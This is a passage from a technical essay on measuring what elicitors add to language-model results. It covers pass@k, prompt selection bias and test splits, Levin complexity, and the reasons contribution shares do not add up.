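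A checker can also pick out a correct answer from random guesses, so finding one this way doesn't show that the model contributed anything. The model's contribution is its improvement over random guessing. If random guessing would find the factors once in 2^40 attempts and the model finds them once in 1,000, the model has supplied about 30 of the 40 bits and selection the other 10. The evaluator must also account for generating 3,000 attempts, which the bit count leaves out.

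### What pass@k and best-of-n credit to the model

Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a problem counts as solved with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The random weekday guesser scores 14% on pass@1 and 95% on pass@20. The higher score includes the contribution of perfectly selecting among the model's answers, which somebody else would have to do. That selection is worth up to log2 k bits per problem.

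How reasonable this is depends on whether the user can identify a correct answer. A programmer who has tests for a piece of code can run them on twenty versions and keep one that passes, so pass@20 is a fair guide to what they will get. Someone who asks which weekday a date falls on and receives twenty conflicting answers has no way to choose.

In best-of-n, a scorer chooses one of n outputs and only that output counts. If the scorer has the answer key, the result is the same as pass@n. If the scorer is the model itself, the elicitor adds only the script and the instructions for choosing. A stronger model acting as scorer could add up to log2 n bits of its own knowledge per problem, which the evaluator should report separately.

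A majority vote needs no outside knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right weekday for a date 30% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining six days. The most common of 100 answers will then be right for about 99% of dates, while a vote among random guesses would be right for one in seven. The only addition is a short script that counts answers, so the information must have been in the weights.

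*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists generating several responses and choosing the best as an elicitation technique. That label fits when the model or a general checker chooses, but not always when an expert does.

### Choosing the best prompt

Choosing one of 1,024 prompts takes 10 bits, whether the prompts differ only in wording or combine 128 wordings with eight scaffolds. The evaluator chooses once and uses that prompt for every later question, so if some prompts really are better, the benefit carries over to those questions.

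An evaluator who chooses a prompt by its score on the test itself tends to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose all 1,024 prompts have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 items. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest score will typically be about 66%. In practice, similar prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which makes the overestimate smaller.

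The Occam bound limits how large it can be. For one prompt fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(observed score − true score ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of randomly drawn items and each item's score lies between 0 and 1. With M prompts, the probability that at least one of them is this lucky is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, M × e^(−2nε²). If none of them is this lucky, the chosen one isn't either, however the evaluator chose it. Setting the sum equal to a small error probability α and solving for ε gives

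ε = √( (ln M + ln(1/α)) / 2n ).

For 1,024 prompts, 100 items and 95% confidence, ε is √((6.93 + 3.00)/200), or about 0.22, so the best prompt's score could exceed its true accuracy by up to 22 percentage points. For a single prompt fixed in advance and tested on the same number of items, the limit is 12 points. For the best of 1,024 prompts on 10,000 items, it is about 2 points.

If the elicitor's choice takes b bits, then M = 2^b and ln M = b ln 2, which gives the bound used earlier for the adapter with 13 parameters. It extends to programs of different lengths by allowing each program P an error probability of α × 2^(−len(P)). If every program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most α. Each program then has its own limit:

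ε(P) = √( (len(P) × ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2n ).

The name refers to Occam's razor, since shorter programs get tighter limits.

The derivation assumes that the evaluator fixed the list of prompts before seeing any results. An evaluator who revises the prompt after each score has no such list, but the bits can still be counted. A score on 100 items has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits. If the scores are all the evaluator learns from the test, 20 rounds of revision can lead to at most 101^20 different prompts, or 133 bits. The limit is then 69 points, which is too loose to be useful. Reading the model's wrong answers between rounds would make it even looser.

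The 66% score is still accurate for those 100 items. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Selection inflates the score only as an estimate of the second measure. The target score δ in task complexity also refers to that measure.

### A test set nobody has used

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union, recommends dividing the items three ways:

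- two to five items for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators shouldn't look at while tuning

It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

Under the Occam bound, a small final set gives a loose limit. If 25 of 100 items go into the final set, the limit for a single fixed prompt is 24 points, slightly worse than the 22 points for the best of 1,024 prompts on all 100. With 1,000 fresh items, the limit falls to 4 points. Even when the final set is small, the split removes the upward bias, so a lucky prompt with a true accuracy of 50% will average 50% on fresh items rather than 66%. The 24-point limit also holds however many prompts the evaluator tried, whereas the limit without a split requires a complete count of them. After 20 rounds of revision,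 the limit is still 24 points with the split, compared with 69 without it.

The network refers evaluators to the AI Security Institute's protocol for more detail on the split. The institute's summary of that protocol includes setting a suitable baseline, running a pilot study and avoiding leakage between training and test data. Its researchers also report negative results to one another. The network likewise asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded. With that record, one can calculate how many bits the selection took.

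Selection can still affect the score after the split. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on each item, and the evaluator reruns only the failures because some looked like software faults. If software faults didn't cause the failures, the expected score rises to 75% by luck alone. A reader who quotes the best of four teams' scores on the same final set adds another two bits of selection.

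### Feedback over many turns

An expert may also comment on a model's attempts and let it try again. Each comment is a message with a codelength, and the codelengths add up over the conversation. With m_t for the expert's message at turn t, the total is

−log2 P(m_1 | conversation so far) − log2 P(m_2 | conversation so far) − …,

where the model supplies the probabilities, as it does for a prompt. Replies limited to yes or no carry at most one bit each, so 20 of them can distinguish about a million possibilities.

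Feedback along the way can be far more effective than choosing among finished attempts, even when the number of bits is similar. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right once in ten tries. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10 billion, so picking out a success takes about 33 bits. If an expert says yes or no after every step, and the model retries until it gets a yes, solving the problem takes about 100 single-step tries instead of billions of complete attempts. The expert's 100 replies carry only about 47 bits, because nine in ten are expected to be no.

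Pass applies prompt value to hints and critiques as well as opening prompts, and credits them for reducing the computation needed as well as for raising the probability of success. An expert's comment can therefore have high prompt value because it spares the model a long search, even if the model would eventually have succeeded without it.

Comments in ordinary language can carry much more information than a yes or no. At three bits per token, a 50-word comment takes about 200 bits, and five of them could hold the entire calendar method. An evaluator who reports only the opening prompt could miss most of what the expert supplied.

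Some feedback also carries over to new problems. When a model is working out the day of the week for a date, "You forgot that 1900 wasn't a leap year" helps with many other dates, whereas "No, try Tuesday" helps only with that one. To tell these kinds of feedback apart, an evaluator can save the expert's comments, add them to the prompts for new problems and see how much of the improvement remains.

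### "No human input" in mathematics

These counts apply to real announcements, such as the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

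The statement describes the successful run but omits the prompt, the number of failed runs and the number of other problems the model tried. The choice of problem may also have contained a hint. Asking for a faster algorithm, for instance, directs the model to try to refute the hypothesis instead of proving it. That hint is only one bit of information, but it could halve the effort.

These omissions hardly affect who should get credit for the algorithm. Even if Anthropic had made 1,000 runs on each of 1,000 problems and published the only success, selecting it would have supplied 20 bits of information, about as much as seven tokens of English. An algorithm and its proof take many thousands of tokens. A computer can also check the model's result in the proof language Lean, so failed runs don't make it less likely to be correct. But the omissions matter a great deal for predicting how the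 model will do on the next problem, since a model that succeeds on every run and one that succeeds on one run in a million can lead to the same paper.

OpenAI's release of 6 October, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is easier to assess because the number of problems is known. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%. Full solutions made up 63% of the results, or about 6% of the problems posed. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This rules out a long conversation with an expert in those cases, but not repeated runs. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't measure how much help the other prompts contained.

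In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's 2026 lecture on the weaknesses of such evidence, including unreported failures, undisclosed numbers of attempts and unclear human guidance. Their benchmark addresses all three in advance. Bloom selected 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and each model works on all of them without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a program can check whether it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none. The gap between 3% and OpenAI's 9% can't be attributed to selective reporting, because the models, problems and budgets all differed.

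*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a fuller account of an earlier result. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half, while the staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

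The encouragement contained few bits of information and no mathematics. Anthropic thought it had helped Claude get past its initial doubts, so it looks like elicitation through a short but valuable input. The change of target is a form of selection. If 100 by-products would each have been worth announcing, and each had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of getting at least one would be 63%. Readers can allow for this selection because Anthropic disclosed the original target and the failed session.

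The Riemann hypothesis was resolved on 20 November. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits the result to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with internal Claude models. Alpöge is a mathematician, so the messages to the models could have contained anything from encouragement to the central idea of the proof. Measuring how many bits the messages supplied would require the full transcripts, including those from failed sessions.

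## Charging for computation and search

A 128-bit key to an encrypted file takes about as many bits to write down as 40 tokens of ordinary English. Someone without the key may have to try 2^128 possibilities, which would take about 10^19 years on a computer that tested a trillion keys a second. A public textbook might take four million bits, but anyone can download it in a second. Counting bits therefore makes the key look like much less help than the textbook, even though the key would be far harder to find without help.

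The example assumes a cipher that nobody can break faster than by trying keys. AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, comes close. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a weakened version of AES. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, explains that the attack works against seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and is no threat to the full cipher. But Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A figure such as 2^128 measures the computation needed by the best known method, so it is an upper bound on the computation required, just as the length of a known program is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

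### Length and running time together

Plain Kolmogorov complexity gives the key almost no value. Suppose a 2,000-bit program can decrypt the file with a given key and recognise readable text. Adding a short loop lets it try every key. The definition sets no time limit, so the longer program counts as a way of recovering the text, and supplying the key saves only the few bits of the loop.

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity excludes such programs by setting a limit of T steps:

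K^T(z | p) = min { |π| : U(π, p) = z within T steps }.

Here π is a program, U is the universal machine, p is what the program receives and z is the output. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out, somebody has to fix T in advance. Levin complexity, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced, instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives this definition, apart from rounding up the logarithm:

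Kt(z | p) = min { |π| + log2 t : U(π, p) = z within t steps }.

If testing one key takes 2^20 steps, and we ignore the few bits needed to encode the loop, the programs for decrypting the file compare as follows.

| Program | Length | Steps | Length plus log2 of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the key | 2,128 bits | 2^20 | 2,148 bits |
| Tries every key | 2,000 bits | 2^148 | 2,148 bits |
| Receives the key from the elicitor | 2,000 bits | 2^20 | 2,020 bits |

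Under Levin's definition the key is worth 128 bits, whether the alternative is to write it into the program or to search for it.

The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin described. The method runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits gets a share of about 2^(−ℓ), so if it needs t steps, the search reaches its answer within about 2^ℓ × t steps. The logarithm of that is ℓ + log2 t. The method needs a checker to recognise the answer when it appears.

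Counting running time also corrects the odd result for mathematical proofs, where finding a proof looked simple because a short program can do it by trying every string. If a proof takes 10,000 bits to write, that search takes around 2^10,000 steps, so the running time adds about 10,000 bits. Unless somebody knows a faster method, a model that finds the proof in minutes now gets credit for saving thousands of bits.

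For long programs, though, Levin's charge is very small relative to their length. Running for 10^24 steps adds only 80 bits, while many of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared differ in length by millions of bits. Their training-data programs must repeat the whole fine-tuning before answering anything, while an adapter program can start almost at once. Levin's charge would hardly change how these compare, but a fixed time limit could rule out the training-data programs.

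Neither definition solves the problem of the textbook. As with the bird checklist, the evaluator still has to decide whether to count the information in it. If that information isn't counted, the textbook adds only the 22 bits for copying the text, which takes perhaps four million steps.

Levin complexity is computable because once someone has a program with a total of B bits, they only need to try other programs that are at most B bits long and finish within 2^B steps. When B is in the thousands, there are far too many to try. Evaluators can estimate Pass's measure by using the language model itself as the machine.

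### Scoring a line of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The simple prompt value compares an output's probability with and without the prompt, but for these models that probability depends on the reasoning the model happens to produce. Pass's measure handles this in five steps. Let y be the context, with or without the prompt, and let z be the output of interest.

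1. Let the model think until it stops, and record its line of thought H.
2. Cut H after t tokens, insert the marker that ends the thinking, and calculate the codelength of z from that point. Do this for every t from zero to the full length of H.
3. To each codelength, add log2 κ(t), where κ(t) is the cost in tokens of an attempt with t tokens of thinking.
4. Keep the smallest total.
5. Repeat with fresh lines of thought and take the median of the totals.

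In one formula,

pKt(z | y) = median over H of min over t of [ −log2 P(z | y, first t tokens of H) + log2 κ(t) ].

The prompt's value is how much it reduces this quantity. The evaluator can calculate this from the model's probabilities for the tokens of z, without waiting for the model to produce z by chance.

Suppose one line of thought gives these figures at four of its stopping points.

| Cost of an attempt | Codelength of the output | log2 of the cost | Total |
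|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 12.0 bits | 4 | 16.0 |
| 128 tokens | 8.0 bits | 7 | 15.0 |
| 512 tokens | 1.0 bits | 9 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.1 bits | 10 | 10.1 |

The best total is 10.0. Thinking for longer would make the output almost certain, but doubling the computation adds one bit and removes only 0.9. If four other lines of thought have best totals of 4, 9, 13 and 25, the median of the five is 10. The median would still be 10 if the lucky line with a total of 4 had a total of 1.

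pKt stands for probabilistic Levin complexity. In the original version, which *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) summarises, a string has low complexity if its Levin complexity is low for at least two-thirds of the random strings that a program might receive as extra input. Pass replaces the random string with the line of thought and two-thirds with one-half. A line of thought may take thousands of bits to encode, but the model generates it, so nobody has to supply those bits and the measure counts only the computation.

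The evaluator chooses the cost function κ. A model reads supplied text in parallel but writes one token at a time, so Pass normally sets the cost of a written token at 32 times that of a read one. The thinking can count as written text or, if somebody already has it, as text to read.

### Why b bits means 2^b times the cost

Take one line of thought, cut it after t tokens, and let g be the probability that the model then outputs z. Somebody repeats the attempt from that same point until z appears. The expected number of attempts N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − g)N, because there is always one attempt and, with probability 1 − g, the person is back where they started. Hence N = 1/g. Each attempt costs κ(t), so the expected cost is

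κ(t) / g = 2^( −log2 g + log2 κ(t) ).

The exponent is the total from step 3, so the stopping point with the smallest total takes the fewest tokens. Raising 2 to the power of each line's smallest total keeps the lines in the same order, so the median total corresponds to the median number of tokens, and 2^pKt is the typical number of tokens needed to reproduce z. If this number is A without the prompt and B with it, the prompt's value is b = log2 A − log2 B, so A/B = 2^b. The argument would fail for averages, because the logarithm of an average number of tokens generally differs from the average of the logarithms.

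In the table, a total of 10.0 corresponds to 1,024 tokens, or two attempts on average at 512 tokens each.

This is the computation needed to reproduce an output that the evaluator already has. The evaluator finds the stopping point that requires the least computation by checking the probability of z at each one, which a person looking for an unknown proof can't do. Each attempt also reuses the same line of thought, whereas an ordinary user who asks again gets a new one.

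A checker removes both of these differences. It can examine the transcript as the model works, so the person doesn't need to know the proof to stop at the right moment. Once a valid proof appears, the verdict "accept" takes no bits to encode, and the total is the logarithm of the number of tokens used so far. Suppose the model needs a median of 2^20 tokens to reach an accepted proof without the prompt and 2^14 with it. The prompt's value is 20 − 14 = 6 bits, and it reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of 64.

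At $10 per million tokens, that saving cuts the cost from about $10 to 16 cents. If the medians were 2^40 and 2^34, the prompt would still be worth 6 bits, but the cost would fall from $11 million to about $170,000. Many more people could afford the proof at the lower price, so evaluators should report both medians along with the prompt's value in bits.

### Twelve arithmetic problems

Pass tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on twelve GSM8K problems, using the first step of each solution as a hint. For every problem, Pass sampled 64 chains of thought with the hint and 64 without it. In one problem, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer on the third day than on the second. The hint was the calculation that 600 birds visit on the second day.

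The hint went at the start of the model's own thinking. In an earlier comparison, putting it in the user's message helped much less, perhaps because the model treated it as a claim to check. So a hint's value can depend on its position.

On six problems the hint had a positive value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the samples, although on five of them it hurt when the model had to answer without thinking. The hint helped on those five because it let the model reach a high probability of the right answer with less thinking. Xie and colleagues' human-contribution score doesn't count thinking, so it would have been negative for all five.

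On the other six problems, the effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. Sometimes the value changed sign from one percentile to another, so the hint reduced the work needed to reach the answer in one part of the distribution and increased it in another, which a single median would not show.

When Pass changed the cost function to count the thinking as text to read instead of text to write, several of the positive values fell almost to zero. In those cases the hint had probably saved the model writing that it could have done unaided. In other cases a large advantage remained, which suggests that the hint had steered the model towards a state where the right answer was more likely.

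Pass offers the experiment only as an illustration, and the sample is small. With 64 samples per condition, the paper's error bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that both estimated medians lie between roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles of the true distributions. Narrowing that range to between the 45th and 55th percentiles would take about 880 samples per condition. Pass also grouped the problems by their results, so five in six isn't an estimate of how often reversals happen.

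### Rare successes

A median doesn't reflect what happens in fewer than half of the samples. If a model finds a valid proof in one sample out of 1,000, the median computation it needs is infinite. If a prompt raises the success rate to one in ten, the median is still infinite, so the prompt's value is undefined, even though the prompt would be extremely useful to anyone with a proof checker.

Achille and Soatto use a measure that includes rare successes. Let F(t) be the probability that the model reaches a checked answer within t steps. Someone who stops each run after t steps and starts again will need 1/F(t) runs on average, at a total cost of up to t/F(t). The search cost is the smallest value of this ratio:

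search cost = min over t of t / F(t).

If a model succeeds 1% of the time within 1,000 tokens and 5% of the time within 10,000, getting one success takes 100,000 tokens on average when each run stops at 1,000 and 200,000 when each stops at 10,000, so short runs are better. A user who doesn't know the best stopping point can follow a standard schedule that mixes many short runs with a few long ones. The expected number of tokens it uses exceeds the minimum by no more than a logarithmic factor.

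Dividing the work by the probability of success prevents a lucky run from making a problem look easy. Somebody could guess 100 bits of a 128-bit key at random and search through the other 28. A successful run would need only 2^28 tries, but only one run in 2^100 would succeed, so the ratio is still 2^128.

The search cost is hard to estimate because rare successes are hard to observe. Suppose one line of thought in a million reaches the decisive idea within 1,000 tokens and all the others take 10^12. The search cost is then 10^9 tokens. An evaluator who samples 64 lines will almost certainly see only slow ones and estimate 10^12 tokens, a thousand times too many. The evaluator would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing one fast line. Even then, a still rarer line might give a lower search cost. Pass prefers the median because estimating the search cost can take exponentially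 many samples.

That preference is a drawback in a safety evaluation. A person with a checker and a large budget needs only one success, so an evaluator who reports the median may miss the case that matters most. Pass also shows how the two measures are related. The conversion replaces the median with the cost that a fraction δ of the lines of thought stay within, and adds log2(1/δ) bits for their rarity. When a checker is available, the smallest total over all δ is the logarithm of Achille and Soatto's search cost.

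An evaluator can compromise by trying a fixed list of fractions, such as 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1,024. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, using 2^14 tokens, the total is 14 + 10 = 24 bits. Selecting one of 1,024 outputs would also add ten bits. Estimating the last fraction on the list takes thousands of samples, and the evaluator will still miss much rarer successes.

Achille and Soatto also apply their theory to prompts. If every bit of a prompt is relevant to the solution, ten bits can make the search about 1,024 times faster, which could reduce hours to minutes. If the prompt sets out the whole plan, the system needs only the time to carry it out. They warn that a system with unlimited time can find any checkable answer by brute force without having learned anything, and they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation. A high score from an evaluation with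 a huge token budget is therefore weaker evidence about the weights than the same score from a small one.

### Rating test questions

Levin's idea can also rate the difficulty of test questions. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, asks models to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, which are the first letters of the chemical symbols in order of atomic number. An item's difficulty is the codelength of the shortest known hint that lets a reference model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses. For the sequence above, the hint might be "chemical elements". A sequence of odd numbers needs no hint, so its difficulty is just the logarithm of the token count.

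Twelve models attempted 51 items that the reference model, Qwen3-14B, had been able to continue with a hint. Success tended to fall as the difficulty rating rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Using only the codelength of the hint gave −0.78, so charging for time made almost no difference. This is expected because the charge is logarithmic, so going from 100 to 10,000 tokens adds less than seven bits, while the hardest item had a rating of 380.

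### The cost of finding the prompt

All these measures start from a finished prompt. Pass notes that adding up the values of a person's messages in a conversation leaves out the computation that went into formulating them. That computation can exceed everything the measure includes.

Suppose the elicitor found the prompt that lowers the median number of tokens needed for a proof from 2^20 to 2^14 by testing 10,000 prompts 100 times each, at 2^14 tokens a run. The search used about 16 billion tokens, and the prompt saves about one million per proof compared with running the model without it. The search therefore saves tokens overall only if people use the prompt for at least about 16,000 similar proofs. Someone who finds the prompt on a website doesn't have to repeat the search, so an evaluator needs to state whether a result describes the tokens used by the first person to get it or by those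 who reuse the prompt.

Expertise is harder to measure than token count. A specialist with ten years in the field might write a 40-bit hint in a minute, while a novice searching blindly might have to try up to 2^40 (about a trillion) hints. The hint's length and value are the same in both cases. In principle, one could measure the hint's Levin complexity given what each person knows, but nobody can write down a person's knowledge as an input to a program. Evaluators can at least record how many people worked on the elicitation, their hours and training, and what they spent on failed attempts.

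Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the two attacks Anthropic published in July 2026 cost about $100,000 each to discover. One was the attack on AES. The other took 60 hours and was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. According to Aumasson, the HAWK attack lowered the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108, which makes that version at least a million times easier to break, though still not in practice. The finished attack, like the textbook, is now free to download, but if the whole $100,000 had gone on tokens at $10 per million, Levin's charge for the search would be about 33 bits. Doubling the budget would add only one more bit, though that could decide whether a small team can afford the search.

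## Combining the measurements into one account

Someone reading an evaluation may want a single figure, such as "80% model and 20% elicitor". The definition of I(T_δ; θ), the information a model contains about a task, seems to offer one. Rearranged, it becomes

C(T_δ) = I(T_δ; θ) + C(T_δ | θ).

The left side is the number of bits the task takes without the model. The right side appears to divide those bits between the model and whoever supplies the rest. In the calendar example, 1,000 = 900 + 100, so the model's share would be 90%.

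### Why the total is a poor base for a percentage

The 90% figure is calculated from two upper bounds, and for a real task the total may be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, for example, used a 4,358-bit program to raise Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. The obvious way to match that score without an outside model is to write the weights into the program, which takes about 4 × 10^11 bits. With that total, the model's share is 99.999999%. If somebody matched the score with a 10-million-bit program that used no language model, the share would fall to 99.96%, and a 5,000-bit program would lower it to 13%. Nobody expects a program that short to solve word problems in English, but there is no way to prove that none exists.

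Even if the total were known exactly, expressing contributions as percentages of it would be uninformative. If the total is 10 million bits, the model's share is 99.997% when the elicitor adds 300 bits and 99% when the elicitor adds 100,000. Both figures suggest that the model did nearly everything, although 300 bits might be a single instruction and 100,000 bits might be a training set that teaches a new skill.

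The equation also describes the shortest possible addition, and the elicitor may have supplied a longer one. If the elicitor in the calendar example wrote 300 bits where 100 would have been enough, the model's 900 bits and the elicitor's 300 add up to more than the whole task. And the equation has only two parts, while an evaluator usually wants to split the elicitor's part among the prompt, the training data and selection.

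### Two cases in which contributions don't add up

Suppose the answer to a task is a string of n random bits. The model's weights contain another random string, R, of the same length. The prompt contains the answer combined with R by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the answer is 1100 and R is 0110, the prompt is 1010. Combining the prompt with R gives back 1100.

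The prompt alone gives no information about the answer, because every possible answer is still equally likely. The same is true of R alone, but the two together determine the whole answer. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) works out this case for Kolmogorov complexity. Apart from terms of about log n bits, each string alone contains no information about the answer, and the pair contains all n bits.

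Suppose instead that the weights already contain the answer and the prompt also includes it in full. Either one is enough for the model to give the answer, and having both is no better than having one.

| | Answer split between them | Answer in both |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone gives | 0 bits | n bits |
| Prompt alone gives | 0 bits | n bits |
| Both together give | n bits | n bits |
| Credit if the model counts first | model 0, prompt n | model n, prompt 0 |
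| Credit if the prompt counts first | prompt 0, model n | prompt n, model 0 |

If an evaluator measures each contribution separately and adds the results, the total is zero for the split answer and 2n for the duplicated one, when it should be n in both cases.

Both patterns occur in ordinary elicitation. When a model guesses weekdays until a prompt names Zeller's congruence, the case resembles the split answer. On 100 dates, the model and the name each save no bits alone, but together they save 273 of 281. When a prompt explains something the model would have done anyway, the case resembles the duplicated answer.

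The human-contribution percentage that Xie and colleagues proposed avoids the estimation problem, because anyone with the model's probabilities can calculate its base. But it always counts the model first, so the prompt gets 100% for the split answer. For the duplicated answer, the base is close to zero, which makes the percentage erratic. A prompt that raises the probability of the right answer from 95% to 99.3% reduces its codelength from 0.07 bits to 0.01. That prompt scores 86%, though it barely changed the chance of a right answer.

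### The chain rule

Total lengths can be added safely if each part is described with the help of the parts before it. The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, as *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) gives it, is

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x) = K(y) + K(x | y),

up to an error that grows only with the logarithm of the larger complexity. Suppose a prompt and a training set take 1,000 bits each and have 400 bits in common. Describing the prompt takes 1,000 bits, and describing the training set to someone who has the prompt takes another 600. The total is 1,600 bits in either order, whereas adding the separate lengths would give 2,000.

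There is a similar rule for the information that two sources contain about an answer z:

I(z : x, y) = I(z : x) + I(z : y | x).

The last term is what y adds for someone who already has x. For the split answer, the first term is 0 and the last is n, whichever source comes first. The total is therefore n in both orders, but the second source gets all the credit.

Rearranging the chain rule gives the symmetry of information:

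K(x) − K(x | y) = K(y) − K(y | x).

A prompt contains as much information about an answer as the answer contains about the prompt, up to a logarithmic error. This doesn't mean that two contributors deserve equal credit, because it compares two strings and doesn't divide anything between them. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that the error can't be removed when the conditions are simply the strings themselves. For a training set of a million bits, the error is on the order of 20 bits, which is trivial for the training set but could be most of a 30-bit prompt.

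Symmetry also depends on unlimited computing time. Suppose a function is quick to calculate and gives a different output for every input, but the only way to reverse it is to try inputs until one fits. Let x be 1,000 random bits and y the function's output. Describing x first takes 1,000 bits, and a short calculation then gives y. Describing y first also takes 1,000 bits, but describing x then takes nearly 1,000 more, because no fast program can recover x from y. With unlimited time, a short program could find x by trying every input, and the two totals would match again.

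One-way functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas (1993) with showing that, if they exist, symmetry of information fails for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. For pKt, the measure that Pass adapted to language models, *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* cites a later result that symmetry fails on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

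A language model also has limited computing time, so its codelengths for the same material may depend on the order in which the material is presented. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* similarly notes that, for its own time-limited measure of unpredictability, the value for Y given X does not generally equal the value for the pair minus the value for X. An evaluator should therefore choose one order, keep to it and report it. Pass does this for conversations by valuing each message given the transcript up to that point, so a repeated hint gets little or no further credit.

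### Averaging over the orders

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to avoid choosing an order in 1953. List every order in which the contributors could arrive, record how much each one adds on arrival, and take the average. With N contributors, and v(S) for what a group S achieves, contributor i gets

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022), which gives this formula, sets v to zero for the empty group, so that the shares add up to what the full group achieves. With two contributors, each share is half of what the contributor adds when it comes first plus half of what it adds when it comes second.

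*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the assumptions that lead to this rule and no other:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two contributors that would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A contributor that never adds anything gets zero.
- If two payoffs are added together, each contributor's shares of them are added too.

These conditions don't distinguish the split answer from the duplicated one. In both, the model adds n bits in one order and none in the other, so the model and the prompt get n/2 each, and both cases would be reported as "50% model". Yet removing the prompt destroys the result if the answer is split and changes nothing if it is duplicated. Anyone deciding whether to keep a prompt secret needs to know which case applies. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains why the average doesn't show this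 difference. With two contributors, each Shapley value is the contributor's unique part, plus half of what the two duplicate, plus half of what only the combination provides.

The shares also depend on how the evaluator divides up the work. Suppose the weights, the prompt and a training set all contain the same answer. Each gets a third of the credit, so the elicitor, who supplied the prompt and the training set, gets two-thirds. If the evaluator treats those two as one contribution, the elicitor gets half. An elicitor could therefore get a larger share by listing the same work as more separate items.

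To measure what a prompt achieves without the model, an evaluator would have to substitute something for the model, perhaps a much smaller model or one with random weights, and each contributor's share would depend on the substitute. The number of groups to measure also doubles with each added contributor, so ten contributors require up to 1,024 measurements.

Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, solve part of the problem by giving combinations of sources their own shares. If a one-bit answer is split between two sources by XOR, their method gives the whole bit to the combination. If both sources hold the bit, each gets half. But the method has no separate term for duplication, so two sources get one bit each whether both hold the same two-bit answer or each holds a different bit of it.

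An earlier framework, partial information decomposition, does include a term for duplication. But Ay and colleagues cite a 2014 proof that, with three or more sources, no such measure can at once satisfy the framework's original axioms, avoid negative amounts, and assign no synergy to an output that merely copies its sources. These methods also need a joint probability distribution over many possible prompts and answers, while an evaluator often has only one prompt and one answer.

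### A profile in place of a share

Publishing the separate measurements avoids these problems. A useful profile has five parts:

- **Bits by source.** The length of each addition, in a stated order, with each one encoded given those before it.
- **Score.** The result on unused questions, with all the additions and, if possible, with each combination of them.
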